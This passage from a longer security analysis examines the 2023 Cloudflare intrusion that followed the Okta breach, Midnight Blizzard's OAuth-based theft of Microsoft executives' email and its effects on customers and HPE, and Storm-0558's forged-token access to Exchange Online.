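That suggests a path from the stolen session to a second administrator's account, and from there to a password manager, where companies often keep the secrets of service accounts. This path would explain how one browser session could expose thousands of credentials, but it is an inference. It is also hard to reconcile with Zaman's statement, in the same broadcast, that Cloudflare had stopped the attacker before they could reach any critical information. Perhaps Cloudflare regarded the theft of the credentials as only a possibility until somebody used them.

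### From the first probe to the removal

Cloudflare's logs show the first probing at 09:22 UTC on November 14. The intruder tried to log in to Cloudflare's Okta tenant and the Cloudflare dashboard but was denied access to both. The AWS account worked but gave access only to the marketplace environment.

On the afternoon of November 15, the intruder used the Moveworks token to pass the gateway and the Smartsheet account to enter Jira and the wiki. The next day they looked for material on how Cloudflare configures and manages its global network. They also used the Smartsheet account to create a new Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and added it to several groups. The new account would still have given them a way in if Cloudflare had then removed the Smartsheet account.

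The intruder did little from November 17 until November 20 and 21, when they seem to have checked that their access still worked. On November 22, the day before Thanksgiving, they used a Jira plugin called ScriptRunner to install Sliver on the Atlassian server. Sliver is a remote-control program popular with attackers and the testers companies hire to imitate them. It gave the intruder continuous access to the server that did not depend on the stolen accounts.

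From that server, the intruder tried and failed to reach a console server in a São Paulo data center that Cloudflare had not yet put into service. Engineers use console servers to control other equipment remotely, so this one could have been a way into the data center. Over the following day the intruder viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the Atlassian server as archives.

At 15:58 on November 23, Thanksgiving Day, the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group, and two minutes later an automated alert reached the security team. Staff began investigating at 16:12, disabled the Smartsheet account at 16:35, and found and disabled the disguised user account at 17:23. At 21:31 they blocked the intruder's known network addresses.

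SecurityWeek emphasized that Cloudflare had shut off the Smartsheet account within 35 minutes, but staff did not remove Sliver until 11:59 on November 24, about 20 hours after the alert. The last recorded activity was at 10:44 that morning, 13 hours after Cloudflare had blocked the addresses. Prince and colleagues do not say what that activity was. It may have been only Sliver trying to contact its operator.

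### What the intruder looked at

| Material | Viewed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jira tickets | 36 | 2,059,357 | 0.002% |
| Wiki pages | 202 | 194,100 | 0.1% |
| Code repositories | 120 | 11,904 | 1% |

These tiny shares are a poor measure of the harm because the intruder was searching for particular things. Prince and colleagues report that the intruder searched the wiki for terms including "remote access", "secret", "client-secret", "token", "openconnect" and "cloudflared". OpenConnect is software for connecting to a private network from outside, and cloudflared is a Cloudflare program that links private servers to the company's network. The tickets covered vulnerabilities, the replacement of secrets, ways around MFA, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The tickets about the Okta breach could have helped someone learn which stolen credentials Cloudflare had overlooked.

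Almost all of the 76 copied repositories dealt with backups, global network configuration, identity, remote access, or the tools Cloudflare uses to set up and run its servers. A few contained encrypted secrets, which Cloudflare replaced even though the encryption was strong.

SecurityWeek wrote that the attackers did not exfiltrate the code, but Cybersecurity Dive wrote that they did. Cloudflare could not confirm either version and decided to treat all 76 repositories as stolen. That seems the right assumption, since the attackers had remote control of the server that held the copies.

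Cloudflare played down the value of the code. It sells a service and does not ship software to customers, it has already published much of its code, and it often describes its algorithms on its blog. Its engineers therefore searched the 76 repositories mainly for embedded secrets and for flaws that could enable another attack.

Prince and colleagues conclude that the intruder wanted lasting and widespread access to Cloudflare's global network. The choice of pages supports this, because documents about backups and network management are more useful for planning a second intrusion than for making quick money. Any intruder might search a wiki for "secret" and "token", so those searches reveal less about the motive. A thief after quick money would probably have shown some interest in customer records, but Cloudflare found that this intruder did not target customer data or customer configurations.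 A second intrusion could have been far more serious, because Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many other organizations.

### Who was behind it

Cloudflare believes that a state carried out the attack, based on "collaboration with colleagues in the industry and government", though at the end of its account it says only that the attacker was "likely a nation-state". Prince and colleagues don't name a country or known hacking group, or say what they learned from people in government.

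The published technical traces are not enough to establish whether a state was behind the intrusion. They consist of a web domain, the digital fingerprint of the Sliver file, and two IP addresses belonging to hosting companies in Bucharest and London. Anyone can rent a server, and Sliver is free. The intruder's patience and choice of documents fit espionage better than extortion, but they would also fit a capable criminal group that planned to sell its access.

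Ranee Bray, chief of staff of Cloudflare's security team, says in *Teamwork for Internet security* (Tomé, Bray and colleagues, 2024) that she was sure the intruder had chosen Thanksgiving on purpose. The timing adds little evidence that a state was responsible, because criminals also like holidays, when fewer people are watching.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that CrowdStrike, like Cloudflare, believed a state was behind the attack. In Cloudflare's account, however, CrowdStrike checked how far the intruder got, and Cloudflare made the attribution itself.

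It is also uncertain whether the same people carried out the October and November attacks. Cybersecurity Dive and Cloudflare both write as though they did. That is the simplest reading, but stolen credentials can be passed to others, and nearly four weeks separated the two attacks. Okta said it recognized the October attacker but would not name it. If both companies are right and the attacker was the same, a state was also behind the theft from Okta's support desk, which Okta has not said publicly.

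### How well the internal barriers held

Cloudflare credits its "Zero Trust" design with limiting the damage. In such a design, each application checks who is making a request, even if it comes from inside the company's network. Prince and colleagues compare the design to bulkheads, which keep a leak in one part of a ship from sinking it.

The intruder had four working credentials, administrator rights in Jira and remote control of a server, but still failed to get into Okta, the Cloudflare dashboard, the São Paulo console, the build system, the release system, the alerting systems, the internal metrics or the network configuration. CrowdStrike looked for activity that Cloudflare had missed and found none. CrowdStrike's findings are public only through Cloudflare's summary, but misstating them would be risky for a listed security company.

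Some of the barriers did not work as intended, though. The intruder got through the gateway because the Moveworks token was genuine. Cloudflare also credits hardware keys, but these do not protect service accounts. Prince and colleagues write that the intruder was able to try to access the São Paulo console because Cloudflare was not enforcing an access rule. They say the attempt failed anyway, but do not explain what stopped it.

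Detection was the weaker part. In October Cloudflare had noticed the attacker within minutes, because resetting an administrator's MFA in Okta sets off an alert. Zaman said on October 31 that Cloudflare would automatically suspend any new Okta user whose creation had no matching ticket. But the intruder's disguised user was in Atlassian, where it lasted a week. Apparently Cloudflare did not watch new accounts there as closely. Misuse of the service accounts was also harder to spot than misuse of a stolen employee login, since programs use them at all hours and a login at an odd time does not look suspicious.

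The intruder triggered the alert that ended the intrusion by changing the Smartsheet account's group membership. The account already had administrator rights in Jira, and the intruder had used it for eight days without triggering an alert. Without that change, the intruder might have had the whole holiday weekend to study the code.

So the claim that the barriers contained the attack is convincing for those nine days. It is less convincing that they would have contained it for nine weeks, with an intruder who was reading about remote access and ways around MFA. Cloudflare evidently had the same worry, since it said its huge cleanup was meant to keep the intruder from using what they had learned to get back in.

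TechTarget's *Cloudflare discloses breach related to stolen Okta data* and Cybersecurity Dive both noted that Cloudflare had already said the October attack was contained. The four credentials gave someone lasting access, which Zaman and colleagues had said the attackers never gained.

### The cost of a limited breach

The cleanup, which Cloudflare named "Code Red", ran from November 27 to January 5. During that time the company:

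- replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 in all
- examined 4,893 systems for traces of the intruder
- reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network
- physically separated its test and staging systems
- searched Jira tickets and source code for forgotten secrets, and deleted every HAR file on its wiki

Cloudflare also sent the equipment from the São Paulo data center back to the manufacturers. Their forensic teams found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the hardware anyway.

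Prince and colleagues write that Code Red occupied a large part of the technical staff and was the company's highest priority for over a month. Cloudflare had 3,704 employees at the end of March 2024, so the project probably diverted a lot of labor. Bray recalled that finance, communications and human resources also took part, and that the security chief could tell any team to put Code Red first. The project had daily meetings, and office hours for employees who didn't know how to do a task they had been given.

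Cloudflare has not published the cost of the intrusion. In its February 2024 annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Cloudflare, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2024), the company wrote that it did not believe past incidents had materially affected its business or finances. The intrusion could still have been very expensive, because even a large cost may not be material to a company of Cloudflare's size.

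Much of the work confirmed that nothing was wrong, but Cloudflare could not have known that in November. It could not take back what the intruder had read about its network, so it could only change the passwords, keys and machines that the knowledge might help someone attack. Replacing hardware that had passed inspection is harder to justify, although a flaw hidden in a new data center would have been very hard to find later. Cloudflare also got some commercial benefit from the effort. Bray said that customers often asked how the company had done so much in 30 days, although the project lasted nearly six weeks.

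### Why it is hard to replace every credential

In October, Cloudflare replaced almost all of the stolen credentials, or 99.92% of them if the list had 5,000 entries. An intruder can still get in with the few that remain by trying the stolen credentials one after another until one works.

An employee's password is fairly easy to replace because the employee notices and chooses a new one. With a service account, the person who knows which programs a change would break may have left years ago. Zaman described this problem in the October 31 broadcast, two weeks before the intruder exploited it. He said staff pause and double-check before changing a credential because they fear breaking a service. Cloudflare had records of where each credential was used, but staff had to piece them together by hand. He wanted a tool that would immediately show what a change would break, then create and install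 the new secret. Bray similarly concluded from Code Red that too much of the work was manual.

This explains delay better than it explains the four omissions. Deleting an unused credential breaks nothing, so Cloudflare's belief that these four were unused was a reason to delete them immediately. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloudflare Hacked Following Okta Compromise*, the security vendor Valence likewise advises revoking anything inactive and not needed. Valence sells products for this problem, but the advice is sound. A cautious company can disable a credential first, wait for complaints, and delete it if none come.

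TechTarget asked Cloudflare why it had thought the credentials were unused and got no reply before publication. Cloudflare may have drawn its list of credentials to replace from an inventory of active services, which would leave out anything marked as retired. Okta told TechTarget that it had advised customers on October 19 to rotate credentials and that it could not comment on what they did afterward. The advice came almost four weeks before the first probe, which gave Cloudflare enough time to act on it.

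Cloudflare responded differently to its next supplier breach, in August 2025, when thieves used stolen Salesloft Drift credentials to copy the text of customer support cases from its Salesforce account. The company disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, then reconnected them one at a time with new secrets (Cloudflare, 2025). This way, nobody has to judge in advance which connections are in use, because a forgotten one stays off. Cloudflare also scanned the stolen text for secrets that customers had pasted into it, and found and replaced 104 of its own API tokens.

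Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for those connections every week. A weekly schedule in 2023 would have made the four credentials useless well before November 14, if it had covered them. It might not have helped in 2025, because the thieves finished copying the data less than five days after they first logged in. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days later, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

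## The Russian intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–2024

In late November 2023, a group working for Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. By January, the group had copied email from Microsoft's senior leaders. It then used passwords and keys from the stolen email to access some of Microsoft's source code and to try to break into Microsoft customers' systems.

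The group misused settings in Microsoft's own tenants. It did not break Entra ID, the Microsoft login service that other companies depend on. The harm spread to other organizations mainly because they had emailed secrets to Microsoft.

### Midnight Blizzard

Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, formerly Nobelium, and other security companies call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. The US and UK governments attribute it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In guidance for investigators published on January 25, 2024, Microsoft traces the group's spying to early 2018 and lists its main targets as governments, diplomats, non-governmental organizations and IT service providers, mostly in the US and Europe. The same group carried out the SolarWinds campaign.

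The attribution is much firmer than Cloudflare's attribution to an unnamed "nation-state". Microsoft named the group within a week of detecting the intrusion, and CISA later named it too. The Russian government had not responded to the allegations by late June 2024, according to Rappler.

### The guessed password

The group got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords against many accounts. Companies usually notice this from the number of failed logins, so the group kept that number low by targeting a limited set of accounts and making few attempts on each.

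It also sent the attempts through residential proxies, services that route traffic through a vast number of internet addresses shared with ordinary users. The addresses change so often that a list of known bad ones does little to help investigators. According to Microsoft, such connections can still set off alerts in Entra ID, because the user seems to log in from unfamiliar and inconsistent places. Microsoft does not mention in its guidance whether any alert went off in this case.

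One of the group's password guesses worked on an account without MFA in an old tenant that Microsoft had used for testing. Inside that tenant, the group found an old OAuth application with what Microsoft calls "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment".

### How an application holds rights in another tenant

Entra ID keeps two kinds of record for an application. The registration belongs to the home tenant, which is the tenant of whoever made the application, and holds the secrets the application uses to log in. The service principal is the application's local account in a tenant where it works, and carries the permissions that tenant has granted. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that Entra ID creates both records in the home tenant when a developer registers an application. If the developer lets other tenants use the application, each tenant that approves it gets its own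 service principal.

Calder's backup tool, which reads every mailbox in the company, could work this way. Its maker registered the tool once, in the maker's own tenant. When a Calder administrator approved it, Entra ID created a service principal in Calder's tenant with permission to read mail. Each night the tool logs in to Calder's tenant with a secret that belongs to the registration in the maker's tenant.

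An intruder who can edit the backup tool's registration in its maker's tenant can add a second secret and use it to log in to Calder's tenant as the tool. Nobody at Calder has to approve anything, and Calder's MFA rules for its staff do not apply. A breach of the maker's tenant can therefore expose Calder's mail even if Calder's own tenant is well protected.

Microsoft was both the application's maker and its customer. The application was registered in a neglected Microsoft test tenant, and Microsoft's corporate tenant had granted it powerful rights.

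### From the old application to every mailbox

According to Microsoft, the group then created more OAuth applications, along with a new user account in the corporate tenant to approve them. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which allows access to all of a tenant's mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

The applications logged in with their own secrets, so the group could get into the executives' mail without their passwords or second factors. It could also have kept that access even if it had lost the test account.

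These sentences leave out a good deal, and two outside analyses try to fill the gaps. *Microsoft Breach* (2024), by Andy Robbins, a researcher at the security firm SpecterOps, works through the permissions each step would have required. *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*, by the cloud security company Wiz, does the same and reaches a slightly different result.

| Step | What Microsoft stated | What outside analysts inferred |
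|---|---|---|
| Entry | The group guessed the password of a test account without MFA | The account could add secrets to applications in the test tenant |
| Old application | The group "compromised" a test application with elevated corporate access | It added a secret of its own; the application had rights equal to a top administrator's |
| New applications | The group created several | Wiz assumes it did so in the test tenant, where Microsoft was less likely to notice; Robbins leaves the place open |
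| New user | The group created one in the corporate tenant to approve the applications | Wiz: the user had administrator rights; Robbins: an ordinary user could have been enough |
| Mailboxes | The old application gave the new ones access to all mailboxes | The group could have taken full control of the corporate tenant |

Wiz and Robbins disagree about whether the new user had to be an administrator because they explain the mailbox role differently. Wiz reasons that an administrator has to approve such a role, so the group must have made its new user an administrator. Robbins thinks the old application probably held a permission called AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, which lets an application grant any permission to itself or to others without the usual approval. In that case, the new user's approval would have been needed only to create service principals for the new applications in the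 corporate tenant.

Robbins's SpecterOps reconstruction fits Microsoft's wording better than Wiz's does, because Microsoft describes the old application, not the new user, granting the role. It also requires only one excessive permission, compared with four in Wiz's version. But Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, warns that the SpecterOps reconstruction is a possible scenario and that nobody outside Microsoft can be sure of it.

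Regardless of that disagreement, an application that can grant the mailbox role can also make itself a top administrator. From this, Robbins draws the most serious inference, that the group had "complete, unmitigated control" of Microsoft's corporate tenant. Microsoft has described only the theft of mail and the access that followed from it. Robbins seems right about what the group could have done, but that is not evidence that the group used all of that power.

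Microsoft did not explain in its guidance or its first statement why a test application had such rights. Wiz infers that a highly privileged user in the corporate tenant must have approved the application. A developer might have needed the access briefly years ago and never removed it.

### What Entra ID did and did not get wrong

Microsoft (2024) said in its first statement that no flaw in its products or services had caused the attack. Every published account is consistent with this claim as it applies to the login service. Entra ID accepted a correct password for an account that required nothing else. It then accepted valid secrets from applications and gave those applications the permissions listed in the corporate tenant's records. The group did not need to forge a login statement or steal a signing key.

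A stolen signing key might let an attacker directly enter the tenant of a customer such as Calder, but full control of Microsoft's corporate tenant would not by itself give anyone an account at Calder. Calder would have been exposed if it had approved an application whose registration the group could edit, or if someone at Calder had emailed a password to Microsoft.

Microsoft's corporate tenant holds the email of people who build and support the products that customers use to log in. They discuss customers' problems, unfixed flaws and investigations, so an intruder who reads their mail can learn things that make a later attack on the login service easier. Microsoft has reported no evidence that the group crossed from its office systems into its customer services.

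### Whose mail the group read

Microsoft detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six to seven weeks after it began. According to a filing to US regulators reproduced by Board Cybersecurity, the company cut off the group's access to the mailboxes on or about January 13. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on January 19.

The role gave the group access to every mailbox, but the group read what Microsoft called "a very small percentage" of them. These mailboxes belonged to members of the senior leadership team and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. The group copied some of the emails and attached documents. As in the Cloudflare intrusion, the small share accessed is little indication of the material's value.

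Microsoft found that the group was at first looking for information about itself. In CyberScoop's *Microsoft critics accuse the firm of ‘negligence’ in latest breach*, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, warned that the group could avoid future detection if it learned how Microsoft tracks it. He added that the security team's mail might describe flaws Microsoft had not yet fixed.

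Investigators found the activity in the logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail. Microsoft credits the discovery to these logs "combined with our extensive knowledge of Midnight Blizzard". Few other companies have that knowledge. Microsoft added that in 2023 it had made the same kind of logging available to more customers.

### Source code and a second wave, March 2024

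In January, Microsoft said there was no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems, AI systems or customer environments. On March 8, Microsoft (2024) reported that in recent weeks the group had used information from the stolen mail to gain further access, including to some source code repositories and internal systems, which it did not name. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems Microsoft hosts.

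The two statements are compatible if the group reached the code after January 19, as the March update suggests. Cutting off the malicious applications had ended the group's access to the mailboxes, but passwords and keys in the copied mail kept working until someone replaced them. Cloudflare had the same problem with its four forgotten credentials. Microsoft had to search whatever ordinary correspondence the group had taken, possibly years of it, to find these secrets, and was still finding them in March.

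Meanwhile, the group continued its attack. Microsoft reported that some parts of it, such as password spraying, had increased as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. The figure refers to attempts, and Microsoft gave no absolute numbers or count of successes, so it is better evidence of persistence than of progress. In an amended filing that day, Microsoft warned that "further unauthorized access may occur", although it had found no material effect on its operations.

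In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, his written testimony to Congress in June 2024, Microsoft's president said that the SVR's hackers used to withdraw once a victim discovered them, but that in the previous six months they had instead put in more resources and fought for control of the computers (Smith, 2024). A company facing such an attacker cannot treat discovery as the end of the incident.

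### The secrets in customers' email

Some of the secrets in the stolen mail belonged to customers, who had emailed them to Microsoft. Microsoft acknowledged in its March update that the group was trying to use them. The Associated Press, citing the security company Tenable, reported that the stolen "cryptographic secrets" included passwords, certificates and authentication keys.

*ED 24-02*, an emergency directive from CISA (2024), ordered US civilian federal agencies to respond to the intrusion. It confirmed that the group had copied correspondence between civilian federal agencies and Microsoft, and called this "a grave and unacceptable risk to agencies". The agencies had to send their first status report by April 8, three days before CISA made the directive public, so they evidently knew of it earlier. The directive did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

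An agency that knew or suspected that the group had one of its passwords, keys or tokens had to act on it immediately. By April 30 it also had to:

- reset the credentials in the applications that used them
- switch off any of those applications it no longer needed
- search its login records for signs that somebody had used the stolen credentials

Every agency whose mail the group had taken also had until April 30 to work out what the messages contained and what harm they could do, even if Microsoft had found no secrets in them. Microsoft agreed to give agencies metadata, such as the sender and date, for emails that contained secrets. A federal investigative task force could request the metadata for all the stolen agency mail. CISA was to tell agencies how to get the full text.

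The wider search was sensible because a scan can find a string of characters that looks like a key but may miss a sentence explaining that a certain system still uses its original password. CISA closed the directive in January 2026, along with nine older ones. HSToday reports that CISA closed this directive because it had achieved its objectives and changes in practice had made it obsolete.

### Notices to customers

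Organizations outside the federal government had to rely on notices from Microsoft, which sent them over several months as it worked through the stolen mail. In late June 2024, more than five months after the first disclosure, Microsoft was still telling more customers that the group had read their correspondence, according to Bloomberg News' *Microsoft Tells Some Clients That Russian Hackers Viewed Emails* (2024).

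Microsoft's June notices offered customers a secure system where approved members of their organization could read the stolen emails, according to the text quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Expands Notices To Customers Over Russia-Linked Email Hack*. This was more useful than a general warning because customers could search the emails for their own secrets. Access in February would have been even more useful, since the group was already trying to use the secrets then.

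The Department of Veterans Affairs is the clearest example of harm beyond Microsoft. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reports that the group found one set of the department's credentials in the stolen emails and used it around January to log in to a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account. The login lasted one second. Officials thought the group was probably checking whether the credentials worked, with a larger intrusion in mind.

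Microsoft notified the department in March, so the credentials may have stayed valid for two months after the group confirmed that they worked. The department then replaced them, along with login details across its Microsoft systems. Luckily, it found that the group had taken no other credentials or sensitive email.

Other named recipients suffered less or have disclosed less. The US Agency for Global Media, which provides news in countries where the press is restricted, said the group might have stolen some of its data but no sensitive personal or security information. The Peace Corps said the notice had allowed its staff to "mitigate the vulnerability" but didn't explain what the vulnerability was. Bloomberg had earlier reported that the breach exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities. Microsoft declined to identify affected customers, so the public list consists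 of organizations that chose to answer reporters. It can't show how many secrets the group obtained or how many it used.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise

Five days after Microsoft's first disclosure, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) reported that it too had found Midnight Blizzard in its cloud email. According to HPE's filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity, the company was notified on December 12, 2023. Since May, the group had been copying data from a small percentage of HPE's mailboxes, belonging to people in cybersecurity, sales and marketing, business units and other functions.

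HPE had already learned in June 2023 that the group had taken a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, as early as May. HPE investigated with outside experts and tried to remove the intruder. It now considers the two thefts likely to be related, so the June investigation probably dealt with only part of the intrusion.

The HPE breach strongly resembles Microsoft's, but the connection remains unproved. An HPE spokesman confirmed that the affected mailboxes ran on Microsoft software but would not say who had alerted the company (Bajak, 2024, *HP Enterprise admits suspected state-backed Russian hackers broke into its email system*). He said HPE could not tell whether the breaches were related because it did not have the details of Microsoft's.

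The group was in HPE's mail six months before it entered Microsoft's, so it can't have used secrets from the Microsoft theft to get in. Bajak writes that HPE was warned on January 12, the day Microsoft detected its own intrusion. According to the filing, HPE was warned on December 12, which means the warning did not come from Microsoft's investigation of that intrusion.

Microsoft wrote in its January 25 guidance that the group had been "targeting other organizations" and that Microsoft had begun to notify them. Alex Stamos, in *Microsoft's Dangerous Addiction To Security Revenue*, took this to mean that the group had breached other Microsoft customers through the same weaknesses, and cited a Washington Post reporter's sources for at least ten such companies. Stamos acknowledged that he worked for SentinelOne, a Microsoft competitor. His reading is plausible, but the group may have targeted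 some organizations without breaching them. It did breach HPE, but HPE's filing does not describe how, so the breach cannot be counted as another case of OAuth abuse.

HPE took much longer to tell the people whose personal information was in the mailboxes. It began informing them on January 29, 2025, more than 13 months after it learned of the breach, according to *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company* (Thomson, 2025), a lawyer's notice to Maryland's attorney general. The notice covers 33 Maryland residents. It attributes no particular misuse to the group and says that HPE had since replaced passwords, tokens and keys and tightened the login rules for powerful accounts.

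### The missing MFA

Microsoft had spent years urging its customers to turn on MFA, so leaving the test account without it drew harsh criticism. Senator Ron Wyden called the breach "wholly avoidable" and told CyberScoop that MFA, which he described as "cybersecurity 101", would have prevented it. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, compared the lapse to leaving a front door open. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote "This is nutty" in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (2024) about a test account that led to executives' mail.

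Microsoft also knew about the method. As TechTarget noted, Microsoft published a report in September 2022 on attackers who broke into administrator accounts that lacked MFA and then created malicious OAuth applications to get into an organization's Exchange Online. Microsoft issued a similar warning on December 12, 2023, when Midnight Blizzard was already inside its systems.

Microsoft answered that if the same team set up the test tenant today, mandatory policies would require MFA and other protections. It declined to tell TechTarget why the old tenant had lacked them. Its answer amounts to an admission that it had applied its rules to new systems but not to old ones. In January, Microsoft promised to apply them to old systems at once, even where this would disrupt its own business, and it expanded a security reform begun the previous November. Smith apologized to Congress for both the Russian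 intrusion and a Chinese one in 2023.

Stamos rejected "legacy" as an excuse because the old system still had working access to the corporate tenant. His point is hard to dispute, since an attacker can use any account that still works, and old accounts are more likely to have weak passwords and no owner who would notice a strange login.

Wyden's claim that MFA would have prevented the attack is probably right, since the group had only a guessed password. But MFA would have left the application's excessive rights in place, so someone who stole a live session from an administrator of the test tenant could still have reached the same mailboxes the same way. If Microsoft had removed those rights, the guessed password would have given the group access to little beyond the test tenant.

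Such rights were difficult to find. Stamos also argued that Entra ID is too complex and gives administrators no easy way to see how accounts and permissions connect, and Robbins's instructions from February 2024 support his claim. To find powerful applications from other tenants, an administrator using Microsoft's web portal had to open the browser's developer tools, copy out raw data and search it for long identification codes, because the portal did not show the names of the permissions. Free tools could automate the search, but an administrator had to know to look for such applications.

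Stamos was angrier about the guidance, which recommended Microsoft security products that cost extra. He compared this to a car company charging for seat belts. His employer, SentinelOne, sells alternatives, so he had a commercial interest in the argument, though he also wrote that better defaults at Microsoft would reduce the need for such products.

Attackers still try to add their own secrets to other people's applications. Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Storm-2949, which had taken over user accounts at a company and tried to add credentials to a service principal there to keep its access if it lost those accounts. The attempt failed because the group lacked sufficient permissions.

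## Failures inside Microsoft's login service, 2023–2026

The Russian group got in through accounts and permissions that Microsoft had neglected in its own tenants. In three other cases, the fault lay in systems that Microsoft runs for its customers. Even if Calder had required MFA for everyone, written strict access rules and deleted every old account, an attacker might still have read its mail or taken over its tenant.

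Only the first of the three cases is a known attack. In the other two, somebody reported a flaw before, as far as Microsoft can tell, any attacker used it. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalog.)

| Case | What went wrong | Who found it | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Attackers stole a consumer signing key, and Microsoft's mail service accepted it for business accounts | The US State Department | 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts |
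| Actor tokens, 2025 (CVE-2025-55241) | An administration interface accepted a token from one tenant as proof of identity in another | Dirk-jan Mollema, an outside researcher | None, according to Microsoft |
| CVE-2026-69836, 2026 | An outsider could run code in Entra ID without logging in | Robert Fitzpatrick, a Microsoft engineer | None, according to Microsoft's corrected bulletin |

### How a consumer key opened business mail

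In May and June 2023, a China-based espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged login tokens and used them to break into email accounts. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major incidents. It gathered information from 20 organizations and experts, but most of what it reports about Microsoft's internal systems comes from Microsoft.

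Microsoft runs two login systems. The older one serves consumers, including people with Hotmail addresses, and Entra ID serves organizations. Each has its own signing keys, and a consumer key should never have worked for business mail. It did because of several decisions over seven years:

1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and rarely. They stopped altogether in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage, and no automatic alert warned them about old keys still in service.
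2. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, because customers wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. It explained in its documentation which keys to accept for which accounts. It did not add that check to the software library that developers used to verify signatures.
3. In 2022, the mail system switched to the shared list. Its developers assumed that the library checked everything and did not add a check of their own.

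Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes the second and third steps. After the switch, the mail service checked that a signature was genuine but not that the signer was allowed to vouch for business users. Anyone with the 2016 key could therefore forge a login to a business mailbox.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key and the missing check together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The key could also have worked in other applications, from Microsoft or other companies, that accepted consumer accounts or had a similar flaw. Microsoft told the Board that, based on its logs, it was confident the group had used the key only for mail.

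The group used very little of this access. Its victims included people at the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives, among them Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, some of them from people preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing that June. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets to lower the risk of detection, so the number of victims does not indicate how many mailboxes it could have opened.

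### The State Department's alert

Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens, but the State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day, a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" triggered several alerts. The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens mail and through which application. State's analysts had worked out which applications normally accessed its mailboxes, so they could spot an unfamiliar one. The rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and called Microsoft that Friday.

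State had this log only because it paid for Microsoft's premium government license, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The license alone would not have been enough, since few organizations studied the log closely and a small company would have struggled to. CISA later reproduced the method of copying mail and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating these log entries. A customer with the right rule could therefore have caught the group, but only if it had the log.

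Microsoft at first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or compromised devices. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, iPhones and iPads in particular, to look for stolen tokens. The devices were a dead end, as the Mac had been at 1Password. On June 26 Microsoft discovered that its systems had never issued the tokens and that their signatures came from the 2016 consumer key. (The Board's dates conflict on this point, because it also writes that Microsoft cancelled the key on June 24.)

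Cancelling the key shut the group out of all the mailboxes, and the group almost immediately began phishing the same people. The cancellation also helped Microsoft count the victims, because the login system no longer used the key and every token signed with it had to be a forgery.

Individual customers had much more trouble investigating. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on June 23 that the group had taken data on June 21, but logs later showed access from June 6. Commerce could not check for itself because Microsoft had kept no detailed logs for customers without the premium license and could only start keeping them from that point. Congressman Bacon received an email from Microsoft about changing his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. Changing it did not protect him against a forged token, and about a month later he learned from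 the FBI what had happened.

### The unexplained theft of the key

Nobody has publicly established how Storm-0558 got the key. For six months, many customers had reason to think otherwise.

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation. By its account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. A timing error left the signing key in the snapshot. Staff moved the snapshot from the isolated signing environment to a debugging system on the corporate network, and scans for stray secrets missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that system. Microsoft had no logs of the theft but called this the most probable way the group obtained the key.

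The engineer's compromised account is better documented than the crash dump. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the engineer came from Affirmed Networks, a networking company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, the group captured a login token from the device and reused it to enter Microsoft's network. Once inside, in 2021, the group looked for documents about identity systems. No direct evidence links this intrusion to the stolen key, but Microsoft knows of no other time when the group was in its network.

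Soon after publishing the crash-dump account, Microsoft realized that it had never found a dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November 2023 but corrected the public post only on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft told the Board it considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, arguing persuasively that customers who believed the first version would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

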